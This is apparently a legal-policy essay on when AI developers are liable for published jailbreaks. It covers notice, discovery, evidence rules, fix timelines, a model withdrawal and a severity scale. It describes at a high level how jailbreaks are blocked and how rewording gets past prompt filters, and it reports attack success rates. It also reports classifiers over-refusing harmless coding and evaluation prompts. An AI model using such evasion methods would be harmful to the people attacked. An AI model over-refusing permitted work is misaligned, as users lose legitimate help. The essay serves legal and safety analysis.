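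How a jailbreak is published could therefore matter a good deal. A researcher who reports the weakness first, waits for a fix and then describes it without the working prompt has a strong defence and gives attackers very little help. The person who posted on day 0 did none of that, but would still have a serious First Amendment defence and might be unable to pay a judgment.

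## When a published jailbreak counts as something the developer knew

The developer in the clinic case will probably say that it learned of the jailbreak on day 2, when the report came in, or later if nobody opened it right away. The patient would prefer day 0, because the developer would then have had two more days to act. No court appears to have decided when an AI developer has notice of a jailbreak. In older drug and asbestos cases, courts have looked beyond the defendant's own account and asked when a reasonable company in its place would have found out.

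### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and deliberate ignorance

American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn about matters within their jobs. If a member of the safety team saw the post on day 0 while browsing X at home, the developer may have had actual knowledge before anyone reported the jailbreak. The developer probably wouldn't have actual knowledge if only a salesperson had seen the post.

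Constructive knowledge is what the law treats someone as knowing because a reasonable person in their position would have known it. In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court extended this to any information that was reasonably obtainable and should have prompted a prudent person to act. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant should have known of the danger. For strict liability claims over missing warnings, the New Jersey court instead required the manufacturer to prove that it could not have known. The Supreme Court of California confirmed in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991) that such claims also require actual or constructive knowledge in California.

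Deliberate ignorance means avoiding confirmation of a fact one already suspects. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that neglects to staff its reporting inbox is merely careless. A manager who tells staff to stop opening reports because they might lead to lawsuits comes close to the Court's definition.

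Constructive knowledge is usually enough for ordinary compensation. Punitive damages are harder to get, and Ramakrishnan cites a modern standard that includes conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. Deliberate ignorance might meet that standard, but simply failing to look probably would not.

Every large developer knows that people will jailbreak its models, and that general knowledge is a reason to build safeguards and keep a response team ready. But the developer can't tell from it which specific requests to block. A deadline for fixing a particular jailbreak can sensibly start only when the developer knows, or should know, that the jailbreak works on its model.

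### What an expert would have known

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of a cancer it had caused. Medical journals had described asbestos disease since the 1920s, but no manufacturer had warned workers like him or tested what its products did to them. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for his widow and held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with research on its product, and courts presume that it knows the findings. It must also do its own testing, in proportion to the danger, and may not simply wait for others to raise the alarm.

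That rule covers research papers fairly easily. One employee could keep up with about two new jailbreak methods a month, or even five loosely related preprints a week. A developer could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors don't read the papers either. In *George v. Celotex Corporation* (1990), another asbestos case, the Second Circuit rejected industry practice as a safe standard because a whole industry may lag behind what it could reasonably know.

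It is less certain that a developer knew of a jailbreak posted on a public forum, but *Feldman v Lederle* supports the patient's case. The New Jersey court said that complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers would have been enough to give a manufacturer knowledge, even if no expert had told it. It added that in fields that affect public health, a manufacturer may have to look for information about how people use its product. Many jailbreakers publish on X, and Anthropic has invited reports of biological jailbreaks that people find on social media, so the developers know where to look. But nobody could expect them to read every private chat group in every language.

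The old cases are less helpful on timing. The asbestos makers had decades to read the literature, and no court had to decide whether they should have read an article on the day it came out. The expert-knowledge rule therefore supports a duty to monitor the places where jailbreaks appear, but it does little to settle whether a developer should check them hourly or weekly.

### From an obscure post to a confirmed report

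The table gives a rough estimate of what different kinds of news would prove against the developer of a hosted model.

| How the news arrives | What it would probably prove |
|---|---|
| A boast on an obscure forum, with no working prompt | Almost nothing |
| A complete jailbreak on a small forum | Constructive knowledge, but only if reasonable monitoring would have found it |
| A complete jailbreak that spreads widely on X | Constructive knowledge within a day or so |
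| A research paper that names the model | Constructive knowledge soon after publication |
| An unopened report in the developer's own channel | Constructive knowledge from the time someone should have read it |
| A detailed report that staff have read | Actual knowledge of the claim, and constructive knowledge of what a quick test would show |
| A report that staff have reproduced | Actual knowledge that the jailbreak works |

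A developer's own monitoring may reveal a jailbreak before any outside source does. If its classifiers flag fifty accounts for using the same odd prompt, the developer already has good reason to investigate.

The unopened report may have a real counterpart. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. This is Barton-Cooper's own account, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and xAI does not appear to have given its side.

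The automated reply is good evidence that the email reached an address the company itself gives out for problems with its models, but it doesn't show that anyone read the email. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business dealings in nearly every state, an organisation has notice from the moment a message would have reached the right person if the organisation had exercised due diligence. The Code does not govern injury claims, but a judge would probably find the reasoning persuasive, since a company could otherwise avoid notice by leaving its mail unopened. By that reasoning, xAI had notice within days. If someone there read the report and chose not to answer, the company had actual knowledge, but only its internal records would show that.

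### False claims, rivals' models and secret findings

People exaggerate jailbreaks, and a developer can't treat every claim as an emergency. In its defense, it would probably cite the Supreme Court of California's *Finn v. G. D. Searle & Co* (1984). Michael Finn went almost blind as a small child after taking massive doses of the drug Diodoquin for a suspected skin disease. Searle, the manufacturer, had read a 1966 medical journal article describing one similar case and decided that it proved too little to justify a warning. The jury found for Searle, and the court upheld the verdict. It thought a single isolated report might not require a warning, because doctors who are warned about every speculative risk stop paying attention.

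That reasoning works less well for jailbreaks. Too many warnings do harm, and finding out whether a drug blinds children can take years, but a developer can try a posted prompt on its own model in minutes without harming anyone. The developer should therefore be able to dismiss a public claim once a competent check has failed to reproduce it, or when the post contains nothing to check. The check must include more than one attempt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a claim turns out to be exaggerated, the developer still has notice of the part that is true.

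The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a developer can investigate a thinly supported claim and still reject it. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, but on the day of the order it reported that it had already reviewed a demonstration and considered the results minor. By then Anthropic knew about the technique. If someone had later used it to hurt a patient, the argument would have been about whether Anthropic's low estimate of the danger was reasonable.

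A jailbreak shown only on a rival's model raises the question of whether evidence about one product gives notice of a danger in another. The same question came up in *Finn*. A 1968 report had linked similar eye damage to Vioform, a chemical relative of Diodoquin. Finn's lawyers argued that the two drugs were similar enough to put Searle on notice, and Searle's experts replied that they were too different for the report to matter. The Supreme Court of California did not have to decide who was right. A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a jailbreak works on its own model, and it has good reason to try, since the same technique often works on several companies' models. It probably has constructive knowledge of the result once a reasonable team would have finished the test.

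The patient could also use earlier incidents on other models as evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed evidence of other accidents to prove a manufacturer's knowledge if the circumstances were similar and not too remote. All the accidents in that case involved gearboxes the same company had made from the same alloy. Two rival models with different safeguards might not be similar enough.

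A developer that receives a finding under a secrecy agreement has actual knowledge of it, even if the agreement forbids the researcher to disclose it. The case is harder when a rival's model has the same weakness but nobody told the rival. The facts in *Celotex* were similar. In 1947 an engineer named Hemeon questioned whether the accepted dust limit was safe, in an unpublished report for an asbestos trade association. The company whose liability Celotex had inherited was not a member of the association, and no evidence showed that the company had seen the report.

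In *Celotex*, the Second Circuit agreed that a report the company never saw could not have given it notice. But the jury could still use the report to decide what the company would have learned by running its own tests or talking to others in the industry. The patient could use a secret jailbreak the same way against a rival developer, particularly one that had not joined an industry arrangement for sharing such findings. However, the researcher who found the jailbreak might have to testify, because the *Celotex* report was admitted under a hearsay exception for old documents, which federal courts now limit to documents from before 1998.

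### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers may prefer not to investigate a risk, because doing so creates evidence that can be used against them in court. Test results and internal memos can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might. The premise that investigating creates evidence is hard to dispute, and lawyers who handle toxic chemical cases have seen it happen for decades.

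The argument also works only if such evidence hurts a company more than it helps. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer can point to its testing as proof of reasonable care. But evidence that the developer knew of the danger exposes it to punitive damages and may lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering.

The best reply to a developer that says it didn't know about a jailbreak is that ignorance is no defence if a reasonable developer would have looked. Under the rule the Fifth Circuit applied to asbestos, a company that never tested its product can still owe compensation for dangers the tests would have revealed. The plaintiff has to show what the tests would have found, which is difficult when the company ran none and has no results. There is little difficulty with a published jailbreak because the post shows what a test would have found. Proof is much harder for weaknesses that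 only the developer's own staff, with privileged access, are likely to discover.

Ramakrishnan also assumes that nothing else forces an AI developer to look for published jailbreaks. Federal agencies can require safety reports from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. California and New York do now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols, but these laws target catastrophes, and a jailbreak that injures one patient probably wouldn't trigger their reporting duties. A law could close much of the gap by requiring developers to log every credible jailbreak report and the date of the fix. A missing log would then itself be a violation, so developers would lose most of their incentive not to look.

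The last premise is that society depends on developers for this information because they hold so much of the expertise and access. That is truer of some AI risks than of jailbreaks, which outsiders often find. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly, and does not conclude that developers should escape liability. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because a company would still have reason to avoid evidence that its model had caused harm.

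It is unclear how much any of this affects what developers do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability explains some of the unanswered reports. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and later backed away from it. That shows OpenAI cares about liability, but not that anyone has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks and publish unflattering test results, which companies trying to avoid learning about jailbreaks would not do.

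### What the patient's lawyers could obtain

If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, a process called discovery. In federal court it covers relevant material that is not privileged, in proportion to the needs of the case. The patient's lawyers would probably ask for:

- the report from day 2, with a record of who opened it and when
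- messages in which staff discussed the post or the report
- test results and severity ratings for this jailbreak and for similar earlier ones
- monitoring alerts and the attacker's conversations with the model
- decisions about how many people worked on jailbreak reports, and on which days

They could also subpoena the person who sent the report and any company that handled it. A secrecy agreement with a researcher would not normally override a court order, although the judge might restrict who could read the working prompt. Advice from the developer's lawyers would stay private, but the facts would not, so an engineer can't hide a test result by copying a lawyer into the email.

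Negligence suits are especially good at exposing how a company made its decisions, because the plaintiff has to show fault. According to Ramakrishnan, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so it could launch a day before Google. Internal records are the obvious place to check this allegation.

Some of the evidence may not last. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If the developer in the clinic case deleted its logs after a similar period, the attacker's conversations would be gone by about day 36, perhaps before the clinic learned that the attacker had used an AI model. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but this developer might not have heard of the clinic, so the patient's lawyers should write early to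 ask it to keep the logs.

### The later-repairs rule

A jury may never hear about the fix on day 12, although it seems to be excellent evidence for the patient because it proves that the developer could block the jailbreak. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to later measures that would have made the injury less likely. The usual justification is that people would hesitate to make repairs if a jury could treat the repairs as confessions.

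The rule has exceptions. Under the older wording in the US Code, which current law keeps in substance, a plaintiff may use a later measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. A developer that tells the jury no filter could have stopped this jailbreak gives the patient grounds to mention the filter that later did. The developer would be safer conceding that a fix was possible and arguing that it took a reasonable amount of time.

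The rule covers only what the developer did after the injury, according to a 1997 committee note reprinted in the US Code (2010). If the developer had blocked the jailbreak for some customers on day 4, the patient could use that as evidence. Some courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident, which they treat as separate from the repair, as a federal appeals court did in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992). The jury might therefore hear about an internal review that found the report had sat unread for a week, even if it did not hear about the fix.

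Federal courts disagree about whether a measure taken after an injury must be a response to that injury to be excluded from evidence. McQuillan (2022), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, contrasts two medical device cases. In *Chlopek* (2007), the manufacturer of a cooling device changed its warning label after the plaintiff's surgery. The appeals court excluded the new label and held that the reason for the change was irrelevant. In *Davol* (2021), a suit over hernia mesh, an Ohio judge required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure. McQuillan prefers the *Davol* approach because otherwise a company could exclude evidence of almost anything it did after an injury.

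This disagreement could decide whether the jury hears about the day 12 fix. The developer probably wrote the fix in response to the report, and may not have known that anyone had attacked a clinic. Under *Chlopek* the fix is still excluded, but under *Davol* the patient has a good argument for admitting it.

California's own courts are more generous to plaintiffs. Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code bars evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault*, the manufacturer of an off-road vehicle had switched its gearboxes from aluminium to iron three years after one of the vehicles plunged into a canyon. The Supreme Court of California allowed the evidence on the strict liability claim, reasoning that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial.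 The dissenting judge objected that companies change their products for many reasons and that jurors would read any change as an admission. That objection has some force for AI models, which developers adjust constantly, but less for a filter aimed at a particular jailbreak.

None of these rules excludes evidence of what the developer knew before the attack. A rule that excludes evidence of repairs, for example, does not cover an email that arrived on day 2.

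### Day 0 or day 2

On the facts given, the developer had notice on day 2 because a report had reached it by then. If the report contained enough detail to test, a reasonable team could have confirmed the jailbreak that day or the next. It should make little difference if nobody opened the report until day 8, because a company that asks people to report problems has to read what they send.

The patient could move the date back to day 0 by proving, perhaps from staff messages, that someone on the safety team saw the post that day. Otherwise the patient would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have found it. Whether it would have depends on where the post appeared, whether it named the model and included a working prompt, and how quickly it spread. A complete jailbreak of a leading model that thousands of people had shared by the evening would probably be enough, though a court might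 still allow the developer until day 1 to find and try it. A post on a forum with forty readers would not be enough, so the date would stay at day 2.

Discovery could also reveal that the developer's own testers had found the same weakness before launch. That would be worse for the developer, because it would have had actual knowledge before day 0 and would have to explain why it released the model without fixing the weakness.

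## How quickly jailbreaks are fixed in practice

The developer in the clinic case deployed its fix ten days after the report and twelve days after the post. It is hard to say whether that is fast for the industry, because no AI developer appears to publish a record of its fix times. The public evidence consists of one well-documented episode from June 2026, a few research results and many signs that old techniques keep working. "Fix" can also refer to several kinds of change, some of which take an afternoon and others months.

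### What counts as a fix

The quickest fix is to block the published prompt. An engineer writes a filter that recognises the posted wording and close copies of it, checks that it doesn't block ordinary requests, and deploys it on the developer's servers. A day or two seems realistic for this work, and the filter should refuse very few harmless requests. But an attacker may get past it by rewording the prompt.

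A developer can instead try to block the whole family of techniques that the prompt belongs to. It trains a classifier on many variations of the jailbreak and on harmless requests that look similar, then measures how many attacks the new version misses and how many harmless requests it blocks. Doing this carefully is slow. In August 2026, Anthropic described an update to Fable 5's biology classifier that took several weeks. The company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted internal and outside experts, prepared new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. Because this update was meant to reduce false alarms, an emergency update against a jailbreak could skip some of the steps, at the risk of blocking more harmless requests.

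Classifiers also go out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on a month of data from 2023 and ran it on jailbreaks from the following months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

The third option is to retrain the model so that it refuses without help from a classifier. Retraining a leading model is expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that the safety training in deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. The developer also has to test the model again, because training that changes one behaviour can change others. Even after retraining, the model may refuse every jailbreak in one family and still be vulnerable to another family.

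*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster routine at a hypothetical developer. The developer collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, and buys others on black markets. It adds them to its training data and updates both the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. The daily update would presumably be a light adjustment, since nobody retrains a frontier model from scratch overnight.

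While working on a fix, the developer can switch off a feature, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Withdrawal protects potential victims as well as a fix would, for as long as it lasts. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had used. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

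| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raises his researchers' finding with senior US officials |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
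| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The technique behind the order came from Amazon researchers, who used it to get Fable 5 to find software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Amazon would not confirm the tests to the press. It acknowledged only that governments regularly consult it about security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

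Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, although it thought the finding was minor. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, and expects whatever gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique.

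The fix also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure. Even before the withdrawal, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

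Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictions like these hamper security teams responding to an attack, while the attackers face no such limits. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, which sells incident response services, so this is partly a customer's complaint. It still matters for the clinic, because an overly broad fix could obstruct the people trying to restore its network.

### How serious was the Fable 5 finding?

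The government cited national security, but Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. In the company's view, the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and weaker models could do the same work.

Katie Moussouris, a bounty expert, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with the report and says the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask.

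The government could find some support in Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block, and the technique did produce a demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic replies that this was a borderline case of routine defensive work, among the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument is stronger, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking Fable 5 to get something a weaker model provides. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from a reviewer it chose.

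### Why the dates do not give a patch latency

The 19 days between the order and Fable 5's return don't measure how long the fix took. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique by 12 June, but it has not said when it first heard of the technique or when the classifier was ready. The model came back when the government lifted its order, so the classifier may have been finished earlier and waiting for approval.

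The conditions were also unusual. Nobody outside Anthropic could misuse Fable 5 while it was offline, so the company had time to test the classifier. A developer with a live model would not have had that time. But Anthropic also had strong reason to hurry, because a flagship product was off the market, and it had help from Amazon and the government.

The dates show that Anthropic took at most 18 days after the order to build and test a classifier aimed at one reported technique. The episode also shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model almost at once if it has to.

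### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly a dispute about how to measure a jailbreak's severity, for which the industry had no common standard. At the beginning of July, Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains, the aim was to help companies and governments discuss these risks in the same terms. The scale has four axes:

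| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or easy to find |

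The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4: none, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0 however easy it is to use. For any other jailbreak, graders can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

One reason Anthropic gives for raising a jailbreak's level is that nobody can block it soon. If the proper fix will take months, a developer using the scale therefore has more reason to add some cruder protection in the meantime.

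Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain and the level are both zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

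Publication can raise the level just as abruptly by taking discoverability from zero to the full score. In the clinic case, the post on day 0 would have given the jailbreak the full discoverability score two days before the developer received a report. So a developer that already knew about a jailbreak privately and had decided the fix could wait would need to grade it again when somebody published it.

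The draft sets no response time in hours or days for any CJS level, and none appears to have been made public since. Anthropic does say it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak immediately after confirming the severity, but it sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. One used to attack a single clinic might fall well short of that. Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should prevent a serious report from sitting unread over a weekend.

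In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, which grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

The Fable 5 finding would probably rank at or near the bottom of Anthropic's scale, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work. Yet it led to the withdrawal of a leading model and a new classifier within three weeks. That speed was due much more to outside pressure than to severity, which is another reason not to treat it as typical.

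### What is known about fix times

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. They write that neither policymakers nor the public can currently see how quickly companies respond. Even Gleave's FAR.AI has no guarantee that a company will act on a finding, and companies decide when to update their safeguards. Still, Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

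Researchers can study ordinary software in much more detail, because public databases record when people disclosed a flaw and when programmers changed the code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 disclosed vulnerabilities that had a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of them, the programmers had committed the fix before the public disclosure, and the median gap between the two was 18 days. That gap starts with the fix, so it doesn't measure how long programmers took to fix a flaw after learning of it. The sample also excludes flaws that nobody fixed. But it does show that the clinic's situation would be unusual for software, where the fix normally comes before public disclosure.

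The safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that the developer needs one month to bring a rising risk back under control. A footnote calls this figure "an arbitrary stand-in" for the real time, so it isn't evidence of how quickly developers respond. The reasoning around the figure is more useful. A developer should estimate how much worse its safeguards could become while it responds, and act while there is still enough margin. One that needs a month has to act on much earlier warning signs than one that needs a day. That gives developers a good reason to measure their own fix times, even if they never publish them.

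### Old jailbreaks that still work

There is better evidence on whether known techniques keep working. The UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreak and the cheap jailbreaks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* both drew on known techniques.

Newer models can still be jailbroken. The security company Gray Swan tests each new release with attacks it collects through public competitions. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

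Those rates are low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts on the Google model and about 50 on the OpenAI one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that suspends suspicious accounts might stop the attacker well before the fiftieth. The results concern chemical weapons, and hacking requests may succeed more or less often.

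None of these tests tracks a single posted prompt from publication until it stops working. A developer might block the original wording within a day while its model remains vulnerable to the underlying idea for years. A useful public record would therefore need to give, for each jailbreak, at least the date the posted version stopped working and the date reasonable variations did.

### Can developers block a whole class quickly?

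Google regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that developers can sometimes block a whole class from a few examples.

The idea of learning from a few examples goes back to a 2024 experiment by Peng and colleagues. *Rapid Response* took a single example of each jailbreak strategy, used software to generate many more like it, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind, and more than 15 for attacks that differed from the examples. The experiment used a benchmark rather than a live service, and the models in it are now old.

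In 2025, Piet and colleagues tested the idea over a longer period. They retrained their detector every week on new prompts, using its own judgements as labels, so nobody had to label prompts by hand after the first month. With 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%. This method did as well as retraining with human labels.

The method worked because most general-purpose jailbreaks in the researchers' data changed gradually, so each week's attacks resembled earlier ones. It failed against completely new attacks. To catch those, the researchers built a separate monitor that tested whether a suspicious prompt also unlocked other harmful requests. The monitor caught some new attacks that the detector had missed, but it raised too many false alarms for its results to be used to retrain the detector automatically.

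The study's conditions were also easier than those a developer faces now. People had written the jailbreaks by hand in 2023, and the study assumed that they didn't know about the detector. Attackers in 2026 can use software to generate variations until one works.

The Fable 5 classifier is the best recent evidence from a real product. It supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on speed, since Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the reported technique almost completely. It also partly supports Google's position, because the fix flagged more harmless requests, and a developer that answered every new jailbreak this way would gradually make its model worse for everyone. Some of the long-term work is undoing that damage, such as the weeks Anthropic spent on the biology classifier.

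Barton-Cooper and Gleave look right about jailbreaks that resemble earlier ones, which seem to be common. Google is right that nobody has a quick way to make a model resist techniques that don't exist yet, but fixing a jailbreak the developer already has is usually easier.

In the clinic case, the developer could probably have blocked the posted prompt by day 3 or 4. That might have stopped the stranger on day 6, depending partly on whether the stranger copied the post or reworked it. A classifier for the whole family on day 12, ten days after the report, would be well within the 18-day upper limit from Fable 5. But Anthropic may have finished its classifier well before that limit, so the Fable 5 dates can't show that a classifier by day 6 was infeasible.

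## How quickly a court could expect a fix

No American court or statute appears to have set a fixed deadline for fixing a jailbreak. A court would ask whether the developer acted within a reasonable time. The clinic's developer could probably have blocked the posted prompt by day 3 or 4, but the patient must show that it should have done so. The developer may also argue that it had no duty to act, because companies have limited legal duties once they have sold a product.

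### Duties after a sale

The Restatement's volume on product liability has separate rules for warnings and recalls after a sale. Under Section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn if a reasonable person in its place would have done so. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out the four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
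- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Roderick Jenks was badly hurt in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of a man killed in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently told nobody else at Textron. The court predicted that New Hampshire would adopt Section 10 and let Jenks's side present this evidence. A jury would see a jailbreak report that the recipient never passed on in much the same way.

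Manufacturers dislike this rule. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes the two professors who drafted the Restatement volume calling the rule a "monster duty". Some states, including Illinois, reject it. The rule would not help the clinic's patient much, because the developer could not have known which clinic to warn, and the clinic could not have repaired the developer's AI model.

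Section 11 is more favorable to manufacturers. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and then handled it carelessly. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, collects rulings from dozens of states that reject any broader duty, and calls the idea of a general duty to recall "garbage". The majority rule is clearly against such a duty, but "garbage" is a slight overstatement, since California's standard jury instructions include one on negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product.

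Courts give two main reasons for limiting the duty to recall. The first is that recalls are expensive. A Georgia appeals court pointed to the enormous cost of locating, recalling and replacing mass-marketed goods. The drafters of Section 11 also worried that manufacturers would stop improving their products if each improvement obliged them to recall the older version. The second reason is that regulators can gather better evidence than a jury about what a recall would do. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the Supreme Court of California gave weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that warnings on a medicine were enough while studies continued.

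The argument about cost mostly doesn't apply when the developer still runs the model, because the developer doesn't have to find anybody's copy and can protect every potential victim with one change on its servers.

A more basic difference is also that Sections 10 and 11 deal with companies that have parted with their product, whereas the clinic's developer was still answering the attacker's requests on day 6. A company must take reasonable care in what it is currently doing, and Choi lists maintenance with design and testing as work that negligence law would examine. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service could hurt it here, because a service provider has even less claim to a rule written for sellers of goods.

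A court might still hesitate to hold that a developer should have taken an entire model offline, because that is much closer to a recall and millions of people may depend on the model. Blocking one prompt looks more like routine maintenance. No court appears to have decided whether Section 11 protects the developer of a hosted model.

### What a precaution is worth

If the developer had a duty to act, the next issue is how much effort reasonable care required. Lawyers often start from a formula that federal judge Learned Hand wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge.

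In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines of some barges moored in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board.

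He reasoned that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it should expect to avoid:

B < P × L

The owner lost on this point and had to bear a third of the sinking loss itself.

Although the case is old, it fits jailbreaks fairly well, because the owner's mistake was to have nobody in place to respond after something else had gone wrong. Hand also noted that the danger varies, and is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. Posting a jailbreak publicly similarly increases the danger from it. But Hand accepted that an attendant must sometimes go ashore, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. A developer could use that passage to defend a response team that does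 not work weekends, though the defence would be weaker for a company whose model runs all night.

The figures in this example for the clinic are invented. Suppose that each day the jailbreak works, there is a 0.2% chance that somebody will use it to cause a $30 million loss. The expected loss is $60,000 a day. Adding an emergency filter on day 4, instead of waiting for the fix on day 12, would avoid eight days of expected loss, or $480,000. The filter would cost $100,000 in staff time and $25,000 a day from blocking some harmless requests, for a total of $300,000 over the eight days. That is less than the loss it would avoid, so waiting until day 12 was unreasonable.

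The result changes easily:

| Daily chance of the loss | Share of misuse the filter prevents | Cost of wrongly blocked requests | Expected loss avoided | Total cost | Was it reasonable to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | All | $25,000 a day | $480,000 | $300,000 | No |
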